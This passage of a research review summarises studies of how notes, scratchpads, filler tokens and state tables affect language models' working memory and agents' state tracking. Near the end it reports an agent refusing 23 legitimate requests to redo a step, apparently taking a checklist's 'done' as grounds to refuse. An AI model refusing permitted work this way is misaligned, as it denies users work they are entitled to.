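The four models that scored above 0.85 without notes did slightly worse with them, and the four that scored below 0.82 did better. Three of the first group were so close to 1 that notes could hardly have helped them, and this ceiling effect pulls the average change down. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −0.04 to +0.19, so the results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a large gain.

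The gains among the weaker models may be partly due to chance. A model's score depends on both ability and chance, and the lowest scores in any table tend to come from weak models whose scores were also lowered by chance. Those scores usually rise on a second attempt even if nothing else has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. This is a serious concern here because each figure is the average of only three runs and the weaker models' runs varied widely.

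The largest gain in the table, by GLM 4.5V from the Chinese company Z.ai, would shrink by about half without one failed run. The model's published averages and standard deviations imply that in one of its three runs without notes, 126 of its 144 replies were unacceptable. It made only 18 valid moves in that run and found 5 of the 24 tokens. The other two runs must have averaged about 0.7.

But luck is unlikely to explain everything. GLM 4.5V, GLM 4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B also had by far the lowest scores on the hard text version of the card sorting, so they really were weaker than the rest. The gain for o4-mini is more than twice its standard error, a measure of the gain's uncertainty. The loss for Grok 4 Fast, though small, is also large compared with the variation between its runs. But each condition had three runs, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

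The models' mistakes suggest that they did use the notes. With notes, the eight models opened a box that could not hold a token an average of 1.8 times per run, down from 5.6 without them. They reopened boxes they had already found empty no less often (7.3 times per run without notes and 8.6 with them). Qwen3-VL-235B's mistakes of the first kind fell from 19.3 per run to 0.7. Its score hardly rose because it reopened empty boxes an average of about 26 times per run, with most of these in a single bad run.

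The wording of the notes may explain the difference. The line about tokens was clear, if ungrammatical ("Boxes that has contained token A: 11"), but the line about empty boxes was ambiguous. In an example that Haznitrama and colleagues published, it read "Opened boxes: 12", which the model first interpreted as twelve opened boxes and then as probably a reference to box 12. The line also left out box 1, which the model had just opened and found empty, although the same message reported this separately. A clearer and more complete note might have worked better.

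### Notes in card sorting

The effect of notes on card sorting came closest to significance in the hard picture version (p = 0.052), compared with p = 0.14 in the easy picture version.

These notes covered the last six turns and listed the features the model's chosen card shared with the given card. In one published example, matching by colour was correct four times in a row, and then a card that matched in both number and colour was wrong twice. Someone who reads these six lines can infer that the rule has changed and is now neither colour nor number, which leaves shape and background colour. The model considered number again despite this evidence before settling on background colour.

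Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the notes help here because they record the model's current guess about the rule, which the history does not. The notes also describe in words what the cards had in common, so the model no longer has to work it out from the pictures. That could be the main benefit for models like Grok 4.1 Fast, which sorted well from text and badly from pictures.

The published comparisons cover only pictures. Adding the same notes to the text version, where the cards are already described in words, could separate the two explanations. If the notes help just as much there, they must be helping with the reasoning.

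### Do models fail at manipulation?

Haznitrama and colleagues infer from these results that people have trouble maintaining information, whereas models have trouble manipulating it and so gain little from notes that repeat the record.

The human half of this contrast is well supported for the box search. The half about models has several problems:

- The two comparisons are not parallel. People went from no record to a record, whereas models went from a record to a record plus notes. Nobody measured how the models would have done without the record.
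- The best models did not fail. With the record in view, five of the ten did better than people on the hard text box search.
- The notes also did some of the manipulation. A model that has only the history must work out which boxes it has ruled out since the last find, and the notes gave it a version of that list. If updating the list were the main difficulty, good notes should have helped. A true null result would instead suggest that a model could not read the list correctly or choose a box from it.
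- The study was too small to establish that notes have no effect, and the weaker models may well have benefited.

The distinction between maintenance and manipulation is also hard to apply to a model that can reread everything. A person playing the box search keeps the state in mind and updates it after each move. A model might do something similar, or it might work out the state from scratch at every turn. *WMIP* (2026), which tests how well models track a state through a series of changes, warns that final answers can't show which method a model used when the whole sequence is visible.

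A model that has the text in view may still use the wrong part of it. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) examines this with the n-back task, in which the player decides whether the current item matches the one n steps earlier. The paper counts errors and also tests whether a model compares the current item with the one it was told to use or with a more recent one.

Models fail at maintenance when the information they have to maintain isn't in the text. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) describes three tasks of this kind, including the number-guessing game from the first section. All 17 models tested behaved irrationally or contradicted themselves. The box search therefore doesn't show that models are good at maintenance.

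### Newer models and similar tests

Newer models have since replaced all ten in the NeuroCognition study. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, and Anthropic from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Fable 5.2. Because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro already had perfect scores on the text version of the box search, researchers can no longer use that version to test whether notes help the strongest models. They would need more boxes, longer games or less obvious rules.

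Models still have more room to improve on visual puzzles. On *VRIQ* (2026), a newer set of visual reasoning problems, three recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) averaged 53.1 out of 100, while the 17 other models tested averaged 26.8.

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported that models that can read images match people at card sorting. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. In the main version of the test, an agent has three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools. Only one group is reliable at a time, and the reliable group changes without warning. The score is the product of the shares of the agent's tool calls that go to the reliable group after each change. For example, an agent that sends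 80% of its calls to the reliable group after one change and 50% after the next scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Ye then added a short instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. The scores of two less capable models rose only slightly, from 0.13 to 0.15 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and from 0.25 to 0.32 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

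The notes in the box search seemed to help weaker models most, whereas this instruction mainly helped stronger ones, possibly because the notes gave the model facts, while the instruction gave it a strategy that it still had to carry out. One study tested only four models and the other eight, so this is tentative.

GPT-5.5's improvement is also less dramatic than it looks, because it usually completed its tasks even without the instruction. For example, it did so in 87% of turns when the reliable group was one that had never worked before. It scored badly because it also kept calling the other groups, which lowered its score even though the task didn't forbid it. The instruction may have taught it more about avoiding unneeded tools than about adapting to change.

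## Why writing out steps helps, and where it does not

In the box search and the card sorting, the notes and hints came from outside the model. A scratchpad adds no outside information, but it can still turn a wrong answer into a right one, because a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token.

Nye and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "scratchpad" for language models in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to write out intermediate results, which raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With these examples, Google's PaLM solved 57% of a set of grade-school word problems, up from 18%.

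Worked examples help a model solve problems, but other researchers soon found that the instruction "let's think step by step" also helps, and that examples with incorrect reasoning still do some good. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, take these findings as a sign that writing out steps matters at least as much as what the examples teach the model about how to solve the problems.

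### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's position collects information from earlier positions and updates its own. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A longer text gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that information can therefore go through at most *L* steps in a row during one pass of a model with *L* layers.

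Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under cup A, and someone swaps cups four times. A model with a scratchpad can write the arrangement after each swap:

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

The ball is now in position 4. Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so writing a row takes little work however long the list is. The tokens of a finished row become input to the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again for the next swap.

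A model that has to answer immediately must combine all the swaps within one pass. It could combine the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth in the same layer, then combine the two results in a later layer. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, about 1,000 take ten, and about a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails on a long enough list.

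Some problems have a shortcut. To find out whether a lamp is on after its switch is pressed several times, you only need to count the presses and check whether the total is odd. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the cups, where the order of the swaps matters.

### What theorists have proved

Theorists compare transformers to circuits of simple logic gates and sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. In the definitions of these classes, *n* is the length of the input, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

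- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, a polynomial number of gates, and AND, OR and NOT gates that can each read any number of inputs. These circuits cannot determine whether the number of ones in a long input is odd.
- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With these gates, a circuit can count.
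- **NC¹** allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of *n*, but each gate reads at most two inputs. The five-cup problem belongs to this class and is among its hardest problems.
- **L** contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.
- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input length. Theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but no one has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length.

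Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a scratchpad adds, depending on how its length grows with the input:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five-cup problem |
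| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A very short scratchpad therefore adds little. With log *n* steps, a transformer still can't determine whether you can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets, unless another widely believed assumption is false.

The results about what transformers can do rest on an idealized model. Each attention head, the part of a layer that collects information from other positions, divides its attention equally among the positions that score highest. It attends to earlier tokens but not the current one. The model also uses a slightly generalized version of a standard step that rescales numbers between layers. The upper limits on what transformers can do hold without these changes.

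Li and colleagues assume instead that the model rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, as real computers do. Without a scratchpad, or with only about log *n* steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰. This rules out the five-cup problem without any unproven assumption, because solving it would also reveal whether the number of swaps was odd, which AC⁰ circuits cannot determine. But with *T* steps, the transformer can do anything a circuit with *T* gates can do.

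In the proof, the model writes one token for each gate. The encoding of each position in the text also stores which gate comes next and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, the rest of the layer computes the output, and the model writes it for later gates to use. The construction may need a different transformer for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one for all lengths.

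Transformers with an unlimited scratchpad can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). But all these theorems concern what a transformer could do with some choice of parameters. They don't guarantee that training will find those parameters, and they don't rule out a right answer on a short problem.

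Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-cup problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five cups. Models that wrote the intermediate arrangements solved the problem, but models that learned from the same arrangements and couldn't read them back as input also did badly. The benefit therefore came from using the written results, not merely from more detailed training data.

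### Erasing the steps

He and colleagues tested whether a model still needs its steps after it has written them. They trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem that uses only the 60 arrangements an even number of swaps can produce. With a scratchpad, the models were always right, even after 128 rearrangements. When they replaced the finished scratchpad with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

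Models trained without a scratchpad could follow more rearrangements the more layers they had, up to about 8 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

Depth doesn't explain all the findings, though. A four-layer model can follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so combining two at a time should have been easy. Yet models trained to write only every second intermediate result, or fewer, did no better than chance. Training probably failed to find an available method.

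The same is true of a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He and colleagues described the problem to it in words, as rotations of an object. With its full reasoning, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler or no reasoning, it was never right more than 3% of the time. A model with dozens of layers should easily be able to handle four rotations in a single pass. Without reasoning, the model also did equally badly on simpler versions that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Written steps evidently also help with problems that a model could in principle solve in one pass but has not learned to.

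He and colleagues changed finished reasoning on competition mathematics before making the model answer. Replacing it with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. Some of this loss could be due to the unfamiliar format, since these models had learned to reason before answering.

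Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The model had already reasoned in the right order and only had to find the sentence that contained the answer, so this result doesn't show that the order of reasoning is unimportant. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the reasoning entirely.

Cutting the reasoning short had a similar effect. Given only the first half of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of the problems correctly. That half already contained the answer to 38% of the problems.

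### Dots instead of steps

A scratchpad contains intermediate results, but it also gives the model more tokens to process. Researchers separate the two effects by replacing the steps with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Each dot gives the model another position to compute at in every layer. But the dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they cannot carry a result back to the first layer.

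Early models did not benefit from writing filler before answering. Wei and colleagues found that a model told to write dots did no better than one that answered directly. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites later tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit either.

Pfau and colleagues then showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. In their task, 3SUM, the model must decide whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A model can check many pairs at the same time, one at each dot, and then look for a third item that completes a triple.

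On lists of 12 items, a small four-layer model scored 100% with dots and 66% without them. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the work into independent pairs. Training on dots alone didn't help, and neither did adding solutions in which each step depended on the one before.

Dots cannot replace written steps that depend on one another. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The filler lets it do more work in parallel, but under the usual assumption it still cannot follow the five cups through lists of every length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies a more restricted kind of transformer, in which each attention head attends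 to a single position. For this kind, solving the odd-or-even problem requires a number of written steps that grows only in proportion to the input length, or a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial.

More recent commercial models can use filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mostly easy competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them with no filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Repeating the question five times also gave 51%. Each condition used the same 907 problems, so these gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the model solved 90.6% when it could reason normally, so filler gave only about an eighth of the improvement that reasoning did.

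Filler doesn't help every model. On generated arithmetic problems, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the question raised the score to 68%. Neither significantly improved GPT-4.1's score.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains in open models. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of small systems of equations without filler and 61% with it. Its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question.

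Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate values from the model's internal state at the filler positions. When they copied this state from one problem to another, the answer to the second problem changed 35% of the time. The intermediate values formed in the same order through the layers as when the model answered without filler, but they were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more positions in which to carry out its usual single pass.

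The content of the steps matters most when the model must track a changing situation. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found that in such a task, filler as long as an agent's own reasoning did not provide the same benefit.

### Which tasks gain

The theory suggests that a scratchpad should help most on tasks with many steps that depend on one another. Published comparisons support this. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. Written steps improved scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On the remaining types of task, scores averaged 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

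Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out steps helped most on mathematics, where the gain reached 66.9 points on one set of word problems. It made almost no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. One commonsense question, for example, asks where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day. The model has to recall that a waterfall would work, and there is no calculation to write down.

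Even within a single exam, writing out steps helped mainly with calculation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Writing steps mainly helped models carry out a plan. But models did even better when they wrote the plan and passed it to a program that solves equations or logic problems.

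These averages don't show that writing out steps is useless for every other kind of question. They come from models from 2024 or earlier that were given an instruction or examples in the prompt, while newer models have had extensive training in reasoning.

Writing steps can also do harm. People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. For example, describing a face can make it harder to recognize later. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks from psychology in which deliberation hurts people and gave versions of them to models. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced the models' performance on three:

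- learning the hidden regularities of a set of sequences from examples;
- visual recognition;
- learning to classify items when the pattern has exceptions.

A written description or rule is a poor summary of what someone needs to know in these tasks. A face has more detail than a description can capture, and a simple rule about a category leads to errors on the exceptions. A model that writes down a bad summary may rely on it, as a person might. But the parallel between people and models is incomplete, since the effects on the other three tasks were mixed.

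### Models that already reason

Reasoning models write a scratchpad without being asked, so asking them for one should make little difference. Meincke and colleagues (2025) found in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* that telling reasoning models to think step by step made them slower, with little or no gain in accuracy. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models also sometimes keep reasoning after a user tells them to answer directly, or discard a correct answer the user supplied and start again. Researchers therefore have to use a built-in setting, or edit the text as He and colleagues did, to find out what the reasoning contributes.

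Switching reasoning on clearly helps with suitable problems, but how it helps is less clear. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates, at each point in a response, how likely the response is to end correctly. In Qwen3 models, the share of responses that looked promising from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61% with reasoning on. The paper concludes that reasoning helps mostly because the model has effectively solved more problems before the response begins. However, a high chance of success at the first step doesn't make later steps unnecessary. Someone starting a long multiplication on paper will very probably get it right, but still needs to write out the steps.

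The survey reports that accuracy often rises at first as reasoning gets longer, then falls. One study reviewed in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. Another found that incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between ideas far more often.

The last comparison is weak evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because hard problems lead to both. Experiments that change the amount of reasoning are more informative. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studies questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was again associated with more failures, and limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced them, so the length itself probably caused some of the failures.

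The effect can differ even among questions that look similar. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped models work out what a speaker meant when the literal reading was wrong. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and simple physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and it switched to a wrong one after further reasoning. A similar cause may explain why models scored better without reasoning on the multiple-choice matrices in the previous section.

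### Steps in prose and steps in code

A long scratchpad also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time and one error spoils the answer, a calculation with 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. Code might help, either because it is a more precise way to write steps or because a computer can run it without mistakes.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 types of task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding paths through networks. The models solved each problem in prose, then by writing a Python program and working through it themselves. Finally, the researchers ran the same program on a computer.

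| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Steps in prose | 17.21% |
| Code that the model works through itself | 17.37% |
| The same code run by a computer | 48.84% |

Writing in code rather than prose made almost no difference, and even a one-point gain is unlikely (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61 percentage points). Running the code added 31 points, and the gain remained large as the problems became harder. In 33% of cases, running a program gave the right answer when the model had worked through it incorrectly. The opposite happened in less than 2%.

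The models had therefore often written a correct method that they couldn't carry out reliably. The six included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and most of them are well behind the best current models, which would probably make fewer mistakes when working through a program. Running the code is still safer for long calculations, because a computer doesn't become less accurate with each step.

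## Notes that track a changing situation

The cup problem is a simple case of state tracking, which means working out the current state from a sequence of changes. Agents have to do this on almost any long job. A customer cancels part of an order, or another program changes a file, and something that was true ten steps ago is no longer true. The evidence is usually still in the context window, but a note of the current state could save the agent from working it out again.

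Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, had language models write notes while they were still reading. A scratchpad normally comes after the whole input, but a self-note can be written at any point in it. Suppose a story says that Alice has the key and later that she has walked to the park. The model can stop there and write "the key is in the park". The note sits next to the text it depends on, and later notes can build on it. Models trained this way generalized better than models that did all their writing at the end. However, if Alice then leaves the park, the note becomes wrong without being marked as such in the text.

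### Files that lock and unlock

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what an agent gains both from reasoning before each action and from keeping its earlier reasoning in view. Their agent manages a small file system with three log files and a report. Each file is in the /logs or /archive folder and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end. It has eight turns and issues one command per turn.

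At the start, the agent sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and names the file, but doesn't report whether it is now locked. The agent can use a turn to check, or work out the answer from the history, which always stays in the prompt.

In one published episode, beta.log and gamma.log start in /logs, both locked. The first announcement is about gamma.log, which must now be unlocked, so the agent can archive it. The second is about beta.log, which the agent can then archive too. The third is also about beta.log, which is now locked again, but by then the file is already in the archive. This agent was not allowed to reason and got everything right, though it used three of its eight turns to check locks.

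Most episodes without reasoning went worse. The table shows the share of move and delete attempts that targeted a locked file. Both models are small and come from Alibaba. The last column is from longer episodes, with sixteen turns and seven lock changes.

| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
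| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Everything, including reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Reasoning at each step removed most of the violations, even when the software deleted that reasoning before the next turn. For Qwen3-8B, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced violations by only another 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In the longer episodes, keeping it reduced violations by 2.8 points, which was statistically significant.

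Keeping the earlier reasoning visible had other benefits. Qwen3-8B wrote less than half as much new reasoning per turn. Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task in 65% of episodes instead of 53%, mainly because it locked the report more often.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's violations were mostly failures to apply the rule, not failures to track the file's state. In 106 of its 112 attempts on locked log files, the latest explicit information in the history was that the file was locked, with no change since. Reasoning almost eliminated this kind of mistake.

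### Notes for an agent that does not reason

Keeping notes helped the agent much more when it could not reason. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions per model from episodes in which the agent had reasoned, and had the model make them again without reasoning. Keeping the short replies from earlier turns reduced the number of rule-breaking commands from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Adding the full reasoning made no further difference. Some of Qwen3.5-9B's improvement came from extra caution, because it also made fewer of the moves the task required.

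They then kept only some of the sentences in these replies. When they kept sentences that only gave a file's lock, Qwen3.5-9B made 24 violations, close to the 26 it made when every reply was replaced with the word "Noted." over and over. When they kept sentences about what to do next, it made 13. Qwen3-8B's results differed in the same direction, with 14 violations for lock sentences and 12 for plans, but that gap is too small to interpret because two identical runs of one condition differed by three violations.

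### When a note goes stale

To study stale notes, Mouseli and Moayedi looked for moments when the agent's last note about a file correctly described it as unlocked. They compared what the agent did next when nothing had changed with what it did when the background job had just locked the file. Each entry in the table is the number of cases, out of 75, in which the agent moved the file.

| | Qwen3-8B, still unlocked | Qwen3-8B, now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, still unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, now locked |
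|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no notes | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, no notes | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, notes raised its unsafe moves from 10 to 31 and its correct moves from 10 to 36. The model acted on the note in both cases and almost ignored the announcement that had made the note wrong. Notes did not make Qwen3.5-9B less safe, so the harm may be specific to the weaker model.

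A stale note can also make an agent too cautious. When the note described a file as locked but the job had just unlocked it, Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in none of 75 cases without reasoning and in 8 with reasoning.

Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had already changed earlier in the episode. The model often wrote that the lock had changed "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked, apparently because it confused the new announcement with the old one.

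Mouseli and Moayedi therefore labelled each announcement with the command it followed and added a sentence to explain that each was a separate event. The labels contained no information about whether any file was locked. In a fresh run, they reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75, but they had no clear effect when the model didn't reason. A date on a note or an event evidently helps only a reader that works out what the date implies.

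### A correct table of the state

If the difficulty were working out the current state, an accurate, up-to-date table should solve it. Mouseli and Moayedi inserted a table of every file's lock and location right before the command in 400 saved prompts. They compared this with giving the model no aid and with having it do its own reasoning.

| Aid before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
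|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| Correct table | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

The table lowered the violation rate per attempted move, but both models attempted far more moves, so the number of violations did not fall. Qwen3-8B checked a lock 18 times with the table in view, compared with 155 times without it. It could read the table, since it answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, but it still moved files that the table listed as locked.

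Unlike the table, the models' own reasoning includes a conclusion about what to do. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by giving Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a nearly identical history in which one file's lock status was different. The model moved the locked file in none of 114 cases with its own reasoning, but in 43 with reasoning written for the version in which the file was unlocked.

Changing only the lock statements inside finished reasoning had almost no effect. After one such edit, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained advice not to touch it, and the model left the file alone. The models seem to follow the plan at the end of their reasoning much more than the facts listed in that reasoning.

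The experiment did not test the table together with reasoning, a combination that might have worked best. Both models are also small, and a stronger one might apply the rule to the table without writing out any steps.

### Showing the state or spelling out what follows from it

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested larger models on longer tasks in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* Their agent manages a purchasing project with up to 18 steps, some of which must wait for others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes the plan. The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's code and the current work-order number. A program can then check the line.

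Every episode contains traps. For example, the user asks for some steps too early and twice mentions a finished step again with a new work-order number. Under the instructions, the agent should do each step once and should only confirm a finished step, unless the user explicitly orders a redo. An episode counts as a success only if the agent makes no mistakes, so a small share of wrong turns can fail many episodes. Without any aid, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of turns correctly but completed only 38% of ten-step episodes.

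Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the state in different ways:

- With the transcript, the agent has only the instructions and the conversation so far.
- With the checklist, each user message also includes the exact status of every step.
- With the per-turn instruction, software works out which step the user means and adds a line about what to do, for example that the step is already done and the agent should not repeat it.

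| Model | Steps | Transcript | Checklist | Per-turn instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 10 | 25% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 38% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 50% | 59% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 10 | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 15 | 63% | 88% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the checklist helped somewhat and the instruction helped much more. The software behind the instruction inferred the state from the conversation, so its information was slightly less accurate than the checklist's. Another version, which blocked forbidden actions, reached 98% on ten steps without reasoning, but it constrained the agent instead of informing it.

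In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user brought up the insurance again. With only the transcript, it repeated the step. With the checklist, it noted that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but repeated it anyway. With the instruction, it only confirmed the earlier work.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such moments from Qwen3-235B's ten-step episodes, changing one thing at a time. The system prompt in this table means the standing instructions at the start of the context.

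| Change | How often the agent repeated the finished step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist in the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist in the system prompt | 21% |
| Instruction in the user's message | 1% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 9% |
| Agent's record of doing the step rewritten as prose | 36% |
| Agent's record of doing the step erased | 79% |

The agent usually treated the request as a new order. In 42 of 52 repetitions, it checked that the step's prerequisites were complete but did not mention that the step itself was already complete. The checklist helped only when it came with the request, and even then it helped less than a direct instruction did.

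Instructions can do more damage than a checklist when they are wrong. In another test, a second model reworded the user's requests, and the software's accuracy at identifying the step fell from 100% to 98%. Success fell from 92% to 58% with instructions, but only from 62% to 61% with the checklist. Success with instructions fell because the agent followed them even when they wrongly described an unfinished step as done or having to wait.

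### What reasoning at each turn changes

When Qwen3-235B reasoned before every reply, it did much better with the transcript alone and had less to gain from other aids. The checklist made no difference with ten steps but added 25 points with fifteen. With five steps, the success rate was lower with the checklist (68%) than without it (77%). The agent refused 23 legitimate requests to redo a step, perhaps because it took "done" as a reason to refuse.

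DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, needed both an explicit rule and the chance to reason about it to complete every episode. An earlier version of the instructions did not say that each step should happen only once, and with reasoning and the transcript alone, the model completed 16 of 32 episodes. Adding one sentence that stated the rule raised this to 32 of 32. Without reasoning, the same sentence raised the number only from 4 to 11.

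### A week of delayed intentions

Zhang and colleagues also ran their agents on PM-Bench, a test of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The test resembles the reminder experiments with people. An agent goes through a simulated week and has to carry out 81 intentions at the right moment. Some become due when an event occurs in the story. Others depend on the time or on a hidden status, which the agent has to look up. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed intentions and wrong choices.

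| Aid | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| List the agent writes itself | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record kept by the software | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction when something seems due | 0.71 | 0.72 |

This time, showing the record worked best or tied for best. It listed every pending intention with the condition for carrying it out, while in the transcript these details were scattered over several days. With the record, Qwen3-235B's wrong choices fell from about eight per run to one, and it missed 2.5 event-based intentions instead of 8.2. But the record couldn't prompt the agent to check the clock, so the agent missed as many time-based intentions as before.

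The instructions prompted the agent to check the clock and the hidden statuses more often, and it missed fewer intentions than with any other aid. But the software had to infer from the story whether something was due. Only 72% of its announcements were correct, and Qwen3-235B followed the incorrect ones too. In the purchasing project, the software could derive the right action almost mechanically once it had identified which step the user meant, which explains why instructions worked so much better there.

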